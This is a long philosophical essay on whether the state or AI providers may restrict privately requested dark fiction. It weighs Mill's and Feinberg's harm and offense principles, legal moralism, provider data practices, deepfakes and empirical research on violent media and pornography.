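# Harm, offense and legal moralism as grounds for restricting private fiction

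## What counts as private fiction, and on what grounds could it be restricted?

Private fiction is an invented story that one person writes or requests for their own reading and that nobody else reads. Today, this usually means that someone asks an AI system such as ChatGPT for a dark story and reads it alone. People have long kept diaries and unpublished manuscripts in much the same way. An AI system, though, writes most of the words in response to the user's request, and a company, called the provider, normally runs the system.

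Legal philosophers have long asked what could justify force against conduct that seems to concern only the person who engages in it, and restricting such a story is a special case of that question. John Stuart Mill answered in *On Liberty* (1859) that only preventing harm to other people could. In a 1958 lecture to the British Academy, the English judge Patrick Devlin defended a wider role for the law, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart became his best-known critic. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had already sorted the rival answers into a list of principles when he revisited their exchange in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* (1987). The standard examples are sex between consenting adults and the sale of pornography. A story with one reader is a purer test than either because it has no second participant and no audience.

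Four invented requests will serve as test cases:

- *The murder story*: an unrepentant killer tells how he committed a murder.
- *The incest story*: two invented adults who are close relatives have a consensual sexual relationship.
- *The invented-child story*: the plot includes the sexual abuse of a child who does not exist.
- *The neighbor story*: the plot includes sexual violence against the user's real neighbor, under the neighbor's real name.

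In each case the user is an adult, has announced no plan to act on the story and keeps it to himself. The murder story describes the most serious crime of the four, yet bookshops commonly sell novels narrated by killers. The incest story has no unwilling victim, even within the plot. Only the neighbor story involves a real person, who knows nothing about it. An objection that applies equally to all four would therefore also apply to much ordinary crime fiction, so anyone who wants to restrict only some of them has to say which difference matters.

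### Five grounds for restriction

*Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986) defines the grounds that people most often give for criminal prohibitions. Under the harm principle, preventing harm to people other than the person restrained is always a good reason for a criminal law, provided the law would be effective and no equally effective means would be less burdensome. In Mill's stronger version, this is the only good reason. The offense principle adds the prevention of serious offense to others, where "offense" covers disgust, shock and similar states that are unpleasant but not injuries.

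Legal paternalism restricts people for their own good. In Feinberg's definition, the harm it prevents may be physical, psychological or economic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it more widely, as interference by a state or an individual with someone against their will for their own benefit. Moral paternalism, which Feinberg called "moralistic legal paternalism", restricts people to keep their character from getting worse. Feinberg thought the idea of a "moral harm" dubious, arguing that becoming a worse person does not necessarily make someone worse *off* unless they already had an interest in having a good character.

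Legal moralism is the view that the law may prohibit an act because it is inherently immoral, even if it harms and offends no one. Feinberg also described a broader version, which covers other evils that no particular person suffers. He called these "free-floating" evils.

The neighbor story shows how the five grounds differ. Suppose five people want to ban it. The first fears that the user will go on to attack the neighbor, which is a concern about harm to others. The second appeals to offense, because of how the neighbor would feel on finding out. The third is a paternalist who worries that the user will become miserably obsessed. The fourth is a moral paternalist who expects the user to become crueler, even if his cruelty never reaches anyone. The fifth is a legal moralist who thinks it is wrong to enjoy such a story, even if doing so has no later effect on the user or anyone else. All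 five might vote for the same law, but good evidence that such stories never lead to attacks should change only the first person's mind.

Feinberg treated these grounds as compatible, so a person can accept several at once. On his account, each principle identifies a kind of consideration that always counts in favor of a prohibition, "even if other reasons may in the circumstances outweigh it". Hart, for example, rejected Devlin's moralism but seemed to Feinberg to accept some paternalism, if reluctantly. Excluding a ground requires a further claim, such as liberalism, which Feinberg defined as the position that harm and offense to others are the only good reasons for criminal prohibitions. On what he called the extreme liberal position, harm is the only good reason.

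Proving that the incest story harms nobody removes one reason for a ban, but it defeats the ban only if the other grounds fail too. If the murder story carries a slight risk of harm, that is a relevant reason for a ban, though it may be far too weak to justify one. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg writes that few would deny that the need to prevent harm to others is relevant, though some might deny that it is enough. The same holds for legal moralism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* points out, Devlin listed factors that should restrain the criminal law even where it has identified an immorality, so for him the wrongness of an act would often not be enough.

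The encyclopedia also points out that Feinberg's formal definitions of the harm principle and legal moralism take different forms. The first concerns what is always a good reason for a prohibition, while the second concerns what can make a prohibition legitimate. Read strictly, the definitions require the moralist to defend a different sort of claim. Elsewhere in the same book, however, Feinberg states moralism in the same form as the other principles, as the view that immorality is always a relevant reason. That version allows a fairer comparison, because the moralist then has no more to prove than anyone else.

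One law can also rest on several grounds. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on paternalism describes a legislature that passes a rule for paternalistic reasons when sufficient non-paternalistic reasons were available. Similarly, legislators might ban the invented-child story out of disgust even if there were also a sound argument from harm. Knowing why they voted for the ban would not settle whether that argument is sound, or vice versa.

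### How private is a private story?

How private the story is depends on where the model runs. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone with a good enough computer can download such a model and use it offline. No provider then receives the request or holds a copy that a court could demand. The text can still be exposed like any other file: a relative might borrow the laptop, malware might copy the disk, a backup program might upload the folder, or the police might seize the machine.

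On a hosted service, the user's request goes to the provider's computers, where software can check both the request and the reply before the user sees anything. A human may review flagged conversations. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, says on its help pages that a limited number of staff and outside contractors may view users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

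Users have some control over this. ChatGPT's temporary chats are not saved in the user's history or used for training, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI removes ordinary chats from its systems within 30 days of deletion, with exceptions for security, legal duties and text it has already separated from the account. Even after opting out of training, a reader of stories could easily release a conversation by accident. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down may release the entire conversation for training.

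When OpenAI identifies child sexual abuse material or child endangerment on its services, it reports this to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse that passes such reports to the police. A report may contain information about the user. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports for January to June 2026. That figure does not separate text from images, or invented children from real ones, and several reports can concern one user, so we cannot use it to work out how often a private story reaches the police.

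Governments can also ask the company for user data. Under the policy it has applied since January 1, 2026, OpenAI (2026) provides this data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of accounts and disclosed data in 62 of them, affecting 84 accounts. The number of content requests nearly doubled to 146 in the first half of 2026, though this is still very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise notes that American authorities may use a search warrant to request a user's content. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that *The Washington Post* found at least 12 American court cases in two years in which chatbot histories played a part.

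A court can order a company to keep or hand over a user's text even if the user is neither a suspect nor a party to the case. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and the court ordered the company to keep consumer chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that this duty ended on September 26, 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders to produce 20 million anonymized conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from two years of use. Removing the account name would not be enough to anonymize the neighbor story, because the neighbor's name is in the plot.

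The provider itself may change hands. Character.AI, a service on which people talk and play out scenes with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement of December 2, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. User information goes with the platform, so that people keep access to their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, and says that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

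Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general opposed Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, and that by their count the data includes the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. The bidder was formed only on November 13, and the company had tried to keep its backer's name secret. Character.AI maintained that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), by the news site anoni.net. The judge encouraged the company to consider an independent privacy ombudsman but did not require one. Someone who wrote a story on the service in 2024 could not have known who would hold it two years later.

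A hosted story is private in a weaker sense than one on the user's own machine. The user has shown it to nobody, and very likely nobody will ever open it, but some people could. It still seems right to count both as private fiction, because a reviewer who opens a flagged chat is not an audience the user sought.

### Three kinds of restriction

"Restricting" a story can mean three different things. The criminal law may punish the user for making or keeping it. A law may instead bind the provider, for instance by requiring it to block or report certain stories. The user then risks no penalty but does not get the text. Or the provider may voluntarily prohibit such stories in its terms of use or train its model to decline to write them.

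Criminal law against the user is the most serious of these, and the only one that affects a person who writes with pen and paper. In an earlier work, *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg argued that to deter private immorality by threat of punishment, the authorities would have to be able to look into anyone's locked rooms, and he thought that loss of privacy far too great. His objection applies unchanged to a story on a home computer. On a hosted service, the company already holds the text, so the police could find it without entering the house. That makes enforcement easier, but the user loses just as much privacy.

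Legal pressure on providers often stops short of a ban. Mealha (2026), in *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push*, describes a broad subpoena from a coalition of state attorneys general. Such a subpoena compels a company to hand over information. It doesn't forbid any story, but it gives the company a reason to be careful. When a model runs on a home computer, a law aimed at providers has no provider to bind and would have to target whoever develops or distributes the model.

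A provider's refusal is different again, because Feinberg's principles concern what the *state* may make criminal. If a company declines to write the incest story, the user faces no criminal penalty and can still write it himself or ask elsewhere. A reason too weak to support a criminal law might therefore be enough for a refusal. But when officials press a company until it refuses, the state may in effect be restricting the user. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that Character.AI banned minors under regulatory pressure.

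## What does the harm principle require before fiction may be restricted?

The harm principle's implications for private fiction depend on what counts as harm and how closely a story must be connected to it. Mill left both questions partly open. Later writers have answered them more precisely, but their answers are not always compatible.

### Mill's argument

Mill's "one very simple principle" is that society may use compulsion against an adult only to protect other people. The adult's own good, "either physical or moral", gives others a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to force him. Mill applied this to the pressure of public opinion as well as to legal penalties. He exempted children and whole societies that he considered "backward", though few would now defend the second exemption. He based the principle on utility, understood broadly as the permanent interests of human beings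 who can improve, and said he was not relying on abstract rights.

Mill wanted complete freedom of thought and feeling, whatever the subject. These are his first examples of conduct that affects only the agent, at least "directly, and in the first instance". He admitted that publishing an opinion seems different because it affects other people, but he protected it too, largely for the same reasons. Private fiction does not need that extension, since nobody publishes it, but it fits a little awkwardly under freedom of thought. Mill's best-known argument for free discussion is that a suppressed opinion may be true, or may sharpen people's grasp of the truth by contradicting it, and the user does not offer the incest story as an opinion. His request looks more like a taste. Mill protected tastes as well, even those others consider "foolish, perverse, or wrong", as long as they do not harm anyone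 else.

Mill argues that even opinions can lose their protection. A newspaper may print the claim that corn-dealers starve the poor, but a speaker who makes the same claim to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment, because the mob is ready to act on it. A private story has only one reader, so it could incite only the user. Mill's example might cover an AI system that urged an enraged user to go next door and attack his neighbor. It does not cover the neighbor story as described, in which the user has no plan to attack and nobody is urging him to.

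Mill also answered the objection that no act affects the agent alone. A man who ruins his health or wastes his money hurts the people who depend on him, and may set a bad example. Mill granted this, but argued that such conduct leaves the private sphere only when it violates "a distinct and assignable obligation" to someone. If extravagance leaves a man unable to pay his debts, the law may punish him for failing his creditors, and he would be just as guilty if he had put their money into a prudent investment. A policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. Similarly, a hospital might dismiss a night nurse who read murder stories while a patient called for help, but it would have the same reason if she had been reading the Bible.

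Mill accepted that "a definite risk of damage" to a person or to the public is also enough to justify restriction. He contrasted this with "constructive injury", which someone does to society without breaking a specific duty or perceptibly hurting any particular person. He thought society could bear such injury for the sake of freedom. If private stories coarsen the culture, that seems to be constructive injury, unless the critic can say who gets hurt and how. Private stories can hardly set a bad example, because nobody else sees them.

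Two of Mill's practical cases are closer to fiction than the corn-dealer is. Poisons have innocent uses, so he opposed banning them, but he would have let the law require sellers to record each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. Honest buyers would lose little, and poisoners would find it harder to escape detection. A hosted AI service already keeps something like this register. But a record of someone's fantasies reveals far more about him than a record of his arsenic purchases, so we can't assume the burden is as light. Mill also thought the law could place a man convicted of violence while drunk under a restriction "personal to himself" and penalize him for getting drunk again. By the same reasoning, if a man wrote a story about his neighbor and then attacked the neighbor, a court might forbid him to write more such stories while leaving everyone else free to write them.

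Mill was less certain about people who profit from other people's vices. He thought the law must tolerate gambling, but he could not decide whether it must also tolerate gambling houses. He saw some force in the argument for excluding promoters with a financial interest, but he called it a "moral anomaly" to punish the accessory while the principal goes free. A law that fined providers for writing the incest story but left users free to write it themselves would raise the same difficulty.

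### Harm as a wrongful setback

Mill did not define harm precisely, and a loose definition can make his principle almost useless. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that if harming someone just means frustrating a desire, a religious person is harmed whenever other people ignore his wish that they change their private behavior, and a fanatical Nazi is harmed when his intended victims survive. By this definition, every private story harms anyone who would rather it did not exist.

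Feinberg (1984) used a narrower definition in *Harm to Others*, the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. To harm someone in his sense is both to set back their interests and to wrong them by violating their rights. Interests are things in which a person has a stake, such as their health, savings or reputation. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a fair competitor is set back but not wronged. A broken promise can wrong someone without setting back their interests if, by luck, it leaves them better off, though Feinberg thought such harmless wrongs were rare. In an earlier paper, he wrote that bad luck or a natural event can defeat an interest but only human beings can "invade" one, so an earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense but none in the usual legal sense.

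A person can be harmed without knowing it. Feinberg even argued that events after a person's death can harm them by defeating interests they had while alive. So the neighbor's ignorance of the story does not by itself prove that it does not harm him.

Feinberg also recognized "vicarious harm". If a mother has a stake in her son's good character, someone who corrupts him can harm her. A critic might use this idea against a provider whose stories make a user crueler. But the mother would have to show that the provider violated her rights, which is difficult when her son is an adult who asked for the stories.

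Fictional characters have no interests, so nothing that happens to them is harm in this sense, however terrible it would be in real life. Feinberg thought an act could harm a person not yet conceived, but only because that person would later exist and suffer the effects, which the child in the invented-child story will not.

### Weighing a risk

Few acts are certain to cause harm, so a usable harm principle has to cover risk. Feinberg's wording in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* includes the "unreasonable risk of harm" to others. Joseph Bowen remarks that theorizing would be easier if exposing someone to a risk were itself a way of harming them, but Feinberg's wording covers risk without that assumption.

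*Harm to Others* contains maxims for deciding which risks are unreasonable. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be to justify a prohibition. Lawmakers then weigh the risk against the value of the conduct, both to the person engaging in it and to others. The loss of liberty also counts against a prohibition, and some harms are too trivial to justify one.

The feared harm from the invented-child story is the abuse of a real child, which is so grave that even a fairly low probability of it might justify a restriction. But what matters is how much the story increases that probability. If people who are already inclined to abuse children seek out such stories, readers may offend more often than other people even though the stories don't affect their behavior.

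The value of the conduct is harder to assess. A legislator who considers the murder story worthless will think almost any risk unreasonable, but a crime novelist will not. Feinberg acknowledged that, with his maxims added, the harm principle loses "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality". A low opinion of someone's taste can therefore influence what looks like a calculation of risk. Counting the story's value to the user, as Feinberg's maxim requires, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

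### Harm through a later choice

Fiction can injure a third party only through what someone does after reading it. Any such injury is a *remote harm*, meaning one that follows from an act only through a later choice. Feinberg included "imitative harms" of this kind among the cases that the bare harm principle cannot settle.

Suppose A publishes a novel about a murder and B copies the crime. The book may have made the killing slightly more likely, and a legislator might conclude that the risk outweighs the book's value. In *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), the criminal law theorist Andrew von Hirsch argued that to justify punishing A, the law must also show that it can fairly hold A responsible for B's choice, a requirement he called *fair imputation*. Normally it can do so only if A was somehow involved in that choice, for instance by encouraging or helping B. Von Hirsch and A. P. Simester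 developed the argument further in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011).

When fiction is private, the person who writes or reads it is usually also the person who might later act on it, so punishing him does not blame him for a stranger's act. But punishing him now for an attack he might commit later treats him as though he could not still decide against it. The law can punish him for the attack if he commits it.

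Earlier intervention is easier to justify when the user has already decided to act. A man who writes out how he will attack his neighbor on Friday has begun to prepare for the attack, even if he calls the document a story. A history of violence, like that of Mill's drunkard, may also be enough to justify intervening early. The four test stories give no sign that the user has decided to act or has been violent before, and a taste for dark fiction does not establish either.

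If the law restricts the provider instead, the provider is A and the user is B. Writing a violent scene on request is not the same as recommending violence. The provider becomes more involved if its system adds practical advice on entering the neighbor's house unseen, or keeps helping after the user says he intends to go there. A rule against such help would not restrict most violent fiction.

### Must the act be harmful, or must the ban prevent harm?

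The fairness objection is strongest against punishing someone for an act that was itself harmless. James Edwards, in *Harm Principles* (2014), shows that "the harm principle" covers several principles. On one version, the state may prohibit an act only if the act itself is harmful or unreasonably dangerous. On another, it may do so only if the prohibition would prevent harm.

Mill's text supports both versions of the harm principle. He wrote that the only proper purpose of compulsion is "to prevent harm to others", which fits the prevention version because it concerns the effect of the prohibition. A few lines later he required that the conduct itself be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", where "calculated" means roughly "likely". He also thought the law could make people testify in court or save a life. This fits the prevention version more easily, although he held that people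 can cause harm by failing to act.

The two versions of the principle usually agree, but they can give different answers about private fiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users request a million neighbor stories in a year and that two of these stories lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Each story then carries a risk of one in 500,000, and someone could reasonably conclude that writing one is not dangerous enough to count as harmful conduct. Yet a ban that stopped half of the stories at random would prevent about one attack a year. The ban would then satisfy the version that requires a restriction to prevent harm, but not the version that requires the restricted conduct to be harmful.

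A ban could prevent harm even if no story had caused any. The invented-child story might never make anyone more likely to abuse a child, but police who search computers for such stories might sometimes find evidence of real abuse. Or prosecutors might be unable to reliably tell invented accounts from records of real crimes, so banning both would make it harder for real offenders to escape.

A ban can also fail because it would prevent little or no harm, even if the stories it targets are dangerous. For example, if a law prohibited hosted services, their users might download a model and run it at home.

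The prevention version may seem to permit far too much. It might allow a ban on curtains, for example, since the ban would probably help police find evidence of some crimes. Edwards considers this objection and three others: that a harm principle lets lawmakers treat people as mere means, that it excludes prohibitions that ought to be allowed, and that it misstates the reasons for many laws. The objection about mere means fits the search example well, since a harmless user would lose his freedom so that the police could catch somebody else. Edwards argues that one harm principle survives all four objections, but he does not claim that this makes it sound.

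He also points out that someone who accepts any of these principles can accept many others. A person could hold both that every prohibition must prevent harm and that the state must never punish someone who has done nothing wrong. The second principle would then protect the harmless user.

Duff and Marshall (2015) likewise decline to choose between the two versions, and give each a different role in deciding what to criminalize. The need to prevent harm may justify a regulation, and breaking a justified regulation can then be wrong even when it endangers nobody. For example, a driver who exceeds the speed limit on an empty road may put no one at risk, but other people still have a fair complaint if he exempts himself from a rule that protects everyone. This reasoning extends less clearly to private fiction. A speed limit delays the driver by a few minutes, while a ban on the murder story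 controls what an adult may write for himself, so the ban would need to prevent much more harm to be justified.

### Harmless trespass

Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) presents a well-known objection to the harm principle. While you are out, a stranger picks your lock without damaging it and naps in your bed. He leaves no trace, and you never find out. By ordinary standards he has not harmed you, but he has clearly wronged you, and few people would object to a law against what he did. Ripstein concludes that a criminal prohibition can be justified without harm. In his view, each person is entitled to decide how others may use their body and property, and the stranger has used your home without permission.

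One reply is that you have an interest in deciding who enters your home, and the nap sets back that interest. David Owens's *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) similarly explains harmless wrongs by positing interests in obligations and wrongs themselves. But if every violation of a right automatically sets back an interest in having that right respected, Feinberg's two conditions become one, and the word "harm" adds little.

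A different reply relies on the prevention version. In *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000), John Gardner and Stephen Shute argue that the law may prohibit an act that harms nobody if harm would result from failing to prohibit it. If strangers were legally free to nap in empty houses, people would feel less secure and spend more on locks. Ripstein could answer that the stranger wronged *you*, whatever anyone else fears. I think this answer explains why the nap is wrong. It does not show that the harm principle would forbid a law against trespass, because a principle can limit what the law may do without explaining every wrong the law prohibits.

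Even if Ripstein is right, his example gives little support to restrictions on private fiction. The napping stranger uses someone else's house, but nothing in the murder, incest or invented-child stories belongs to another person in that way. The neighbor story uses a real man's name, but he keeps full control of his body and his house. If describing him without permission were a kind of trespass, so would be writing an angry diary entry about him. Someone might defend a narrower right not to appear in other people's sexual writing, but that right would need a separate argument.

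### What each story would need

The victim in the murder story is invented, so anyone who wants to restrict the story on grounds of harm must show that it puts a real person in danger. They must also explain why it is more dangerous than a published crime novel. The story might be more dangerous if the killer's account included a workable recipe for a poison, which could help a real murderer. But the recipe would help him just as much in a chemistry manual, and a provider could leave it out without losing the story.

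The argument against the incest story needs more steps. If a reader imitated the plot exactly, with an adult relative who freely agreed, the relative would not be harmed in Feinberg's sense, because he held that one cannot wrong a person by doing what that person fully consents to. The imitation might wrong somebody else, such as a deceived spouse. Otherwise, a critic would have to show that the story leads to something its plot does not contain, such as coercion.

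The harm feared from the invented-child story is grave, so the argument for restricting it can rest on a lower probability of harm, but it still requires some evidence that the story makes the abuse of real children more likely or that a ban would help prevent such abuse in some other way. If the user based the character on a child he knew, that child's interests would also matter. If he showed the story to a child, that would be a separate act affecting a real person, and the story would no longer be private fiction.

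The neighbor is real, so he could be harmed. But while the text stays private, it does not change what anyone thinks of him or how anyone treats him. Any distress he felt on finding out would fall under the offense principle, although Simester and von Hirsch, in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, consider whether offensive conduct must also lead to harm before the law may punish it.

The harm argument could rest on the chance that the user will attack the neighbor, which raises the problem of fair imputation again. It could also rest on the chance of a leak, since a story that became public could damage the neighbor's reputation and his sense of safety at home. The user would then have wronged him, at least by carelessness. But Feinberg's harm principle also requires that no equally effective measure be less burdensome. Changing the neighbor's name and a few identifying details would remove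 most of the danger from a leak while leaving nearly all of the user's story intact.

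## Can a story with only one reader lead to harm to other people?

To restrict a story under the harm principle, a critic has to explain how it could lead to somebody getting hurt. There are six main possibilities:

- People may get hurt while others make the material or collect the data that trains the AI model.
- The story may use a real person as a character.
- It may contain information that would help someone commit a crime.
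- Other people may read it later, or an abuser may use it to groom a child.
- Invented crimes may take up investigators' time.
- The reader may start to treat other people worse.

Nearly all the research concerns the reader's conduct. The other ways a story might lead to harm need less evidence, but we have to work out which still apply, because some can't occur when the story has only one reader.

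### Injuries in making the material

A photograph of child abuse exists only because somebody abused a child, and people who buy such photographs give abusers a reason to make more. That is a much firmer basis for a ban than any objection to invented material. Someone who writes the invented-child story with pen and paper hurts nobody in writing it, however vile the plot.

AI systems complicate this a little, because a language model learns to write from large amounts of text, some of which may describe real crimes, such as court judgments, news reports and victims' memoirs. An image generator may have learned from photographs of real abuse, so its pictures depend partly on the record of a crime. Most written accounts are less troubling, since nobody abused a child in order to write a judgment or a memoir. But some abusers write down what they have done, and a careless developer could collect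 those accounts too.

In either case, the developer collected the data before the user asked for anything. Refusing his request would not undo that, and the same complaint would apply if he had asked the model for a cake recipe. The complaint is a good reason to make developers check their training data, but it counts against the story only if requests like his encourage the developer to collect more. That might happen if paying customers wanted more realistic abuse scenes and the company looked for victims' accounts to improve them.

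### A real person as a character

The neighbor story resembles a pornographic deepfake, a realistic fake image or video of a real person. James Ravi Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that existing accounts of deepfakes focus on psychological or reputational harm to the victims, damage to our ability to trust images and sounds, and the perpetuation of social injustice. While the neighbor story stays private, it can hardly cause the first two harms, since the neighbor has never heard of it and its only reader knows that the events never happened.

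The philosopher Carl Öhman devised a case that removes these harms from deepfakes as well. B makes a pornographic video with A's face, knowing that A would object, but the technology guarantees that A will never find out and that B can never share the video. Öhman expects most people to think B has still done something wrong. Yet most people also accept private sexual fantasies about someone who has not consented, and under these guarantees it is hard to find a morally important difference between the fantasy and the video. This conflict is the "pervert's dilemma". The Prindle Institute's *Deepfake Porn and the Pervert's Dilemma* raises the same question about pornography that people customize with AI.

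Öhman resolves the problem by considering pornographic deepfakes as a whole practice. Men make most of them, usually of women who have not consented, and he sees the practice as part of a system that reduces women to sexual objects. He thinks sexual fantasy in general does not play that role, although the content of some fantasies may be objectionable. He accepts that a single video on its own, with his guarantees in place, is no worse than a fantasy.

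That concession makes his solution hard to use against the neighbor story. A deepfake on a public website may influence how thousands of viewers think about women. A text that one man reads at home can directly influence only his own attitudes, so it can contribute to a wider injustice only through his later behavior. Öhman was also explaining a moral judgment, and his explanation does not by itself identify anyone a legal ban on the text could protect.

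Text is also closer to fantasy than video is. A convincing deepfake looks like a recording, and someone who has watched one may find it hard to forget even though he knows it is false. This could matter if it depicts a neighbor he meets every morning. A written scene might affect him similarly, but it does not look like evidence that anything happened. Some philosophers argue that distributing a deepfake violates a person's right not to have others tamper with their social identity. Even on that view, making one for private use may not be inherently wrong, since the maker need not intend to change how anyone else sees the person.

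Writing about a real person, such as a neighbor, could tempt the user to intrude on that person. To make the story convincing, the user might photograph the neighbor's windows or record when he comes home. That could frighten or endanger the neighbor even if the user never wrote the story, and a law against stalking can deal with it without mentioning fiction.

### Information that works outside the story

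A story with only one reader can still lead to harm to other people if it contains a working method for a serious crime, such as a poison recipe in a murder story, because that reader could use it. Text is often more dangerous than a picture in this respect because a procedure is easier to explain in words.

Few stories contain information that would help a reader harm someone. The information has to be correct, detailed enough to follow and hard for that reader to find elsewhere. A murder scene rarely needs any of this, because the reader only has to believe that the killer knows what he is doing. A user who keeps asking whether the method would work in real life is no longer asking about the story, and may have invented it to get around the model's refusals.

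### Later readers and grooming

The user could easily send the story to a friend or post it online at any time, so a critic can reasonably take that risk into account. The damage would then depend partly on the medium. A realistic fake photograph of the neighbor could deceive his employer or be used to blackmail him. People can more easily dismiss a written scene as invention, although a story in the form of a diary might convince somebody.

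An abuser might also show a child a story in which sex between adults and children seems normal. Unlike a printed book, an AI system could quickly adapt the story to include the child's own name and favorite places. But abusers also groom children with sweets, toys and adult pornography, and the wrong lies in how they use these things. A law against showing sexual material to a child applies no matter who wrote the text, and it doesn't affect a user who shows the story to nobody.

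### Work for investigators

Realistic fake images of child abuse can take police time away from real children who need help, because officers may try to identify a child who does not exist. A text contains no face or bedroom for them to identify. But an officer who finds the neighbor story may not be able to tell whether it is a fantasy or a plan, so it would be sensible to check on the neighbor.

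A story on a home computer creates no work for the police until someone searches the machine. On a hosted service, the amount of work depends largely on what the provider reports. A company that forwarded every story with an invented victim would create much of that work through its own policy. It could reduce the work by marking reports of text about apparently fictional people, or by forwarding only stories that suggest a real victim. The people who review flagged stories may also find them distressing, and this happens more often as the company monitors more.

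### Rehearsal, substitution or a common cause?

That leaves the reader's own conduct, which is probably what most people worry about. Suppose a survey finds that men who read violent sexual stories commit more sexual assaults than men who do not. One explanation is *rehearsal*, in which enjoying an act in fiction makes it more attractive, or at least easier to contemplate. Another is a *common cause*, such as hostility toward women, that leads some men both to read the stories and to commit assaults. Or the stories may be a *substitute*, in which case these men would have committed even more assaults without them.

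The survey cannot show which explanation is right, but their predictions differ. Access to the stories should increase later offending if they serve as rehearsal and reduce it if they serve as a substitute. If a common cause explains the whole link, access should make no difference, and the link should fade when researchers compare men who are similar in other respects. Different explanations may also hold for different readers.

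### Violent games

The murder story resembles violent video games, which researchers have studied for decades. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 and an equal number of their parents or other carers. The teenagers named the games they had played most in the past month and said how long they spent on each. A coder looked up whether the official European rating marked each game as violent. The carers answered questions about the teenagers' behavior, such as whether they often fought with or bullied other children.

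The study used an analysis plan fixed in advance. After adjustment for gender and aggressive personality traits, the correlation between violent play and aggressive behavior was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The result was far smaller than an earlier pooled estimate of 0.21, from 37 studies with more than 29,000 participants.

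Fixing the analysis in advance matters a great deal in this field. Researchers have scored the most common laboratory test of aggression in more than 155 different ways, which makes it easy to find a result by accident. In Przybylski and Weinstein's own data, teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time on video games also tended to be more aggressive, with a correlation of 0.25. A less careful team could have published that correlation as its main finding.

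The study rules out a correlation of 0.21 fairly convincingly, but not one of 0.05, so it does not show that violent games have no effect. The correlation was about 0.08 before the controls for personality, and if games had made some teenagers more aggressive in temperament, those controls would have hidden part of the effect. The teenagers were also surveyed only once, so the study has no data on them as adults. Still, these numbers give very little support even to someone who thinks that interactive violence must be worse than violence on the page.

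### Pornography and sexual aggression

The evidence on pornography is more relevant to the sexual stories, and researchers disagree about it more. In *A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression* (2016), Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus pooled 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression, with an average correlation of about 0.28. The link appeared among both men and women, and in studies that followed people over time as well as in single surveys. It was stronger for verbal than for physical sexual aggression, and violent content may have strengthened it.

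Ferguson and Hartley (2022), in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, reached a more skeptical conclusion from experiments, surveys and crime statistics going back to the 1970s. They found no good evidence linking nonviolent pornography to sexual aggression, and a weak link for violent pornography. They could not tell whether violent pornography made men more aggressive or aggressive men preferred it. Better-designed studies tended to find weaker links, and studies that cited the earlier literature selectively tended to find stronger ones.

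A third meta-analysis, *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes*, is closer to Wright's. Burnay, Kepes and Bushman (2022) covered 166 studies and more than 124,000 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, with 0.25 for violent sexual media and 0.15 for nonviolent sexual media. They did not think publication bias explained much of this. But their outcomes include thoughts and attitudes as well as behavior, and a more sexist answer on a questionnaire does not mean that a man will assault anyone.

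So the three teams disagree less about violent pornography than their conclusions suggest. All found some association, and they mainly dispute its size and cause. A correlation of 0.28 would be quite large if pornography caused all of it, but if a common cause produced most of it, banning pornography would achieve much less than the correlation seems to imply.

A recent Australian survey shows how much the link between violent pornography and sexual violence can shrink after adjustment for other differences between men. In *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men*, Dowling and Doherty (2025) analyzed answers from 1,915 heterosexual men aged 20 to 45. Among those who had deliberately watched violent pornography more than a year earlier, 19.1% reported committing sexual violence in the past year, compared with 7.6% of the others. After Dowling and Doherty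 adjusted for differences such as self-control, abusive friends and earlier sexual violence, the figures were 13.8% and 12.2%, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

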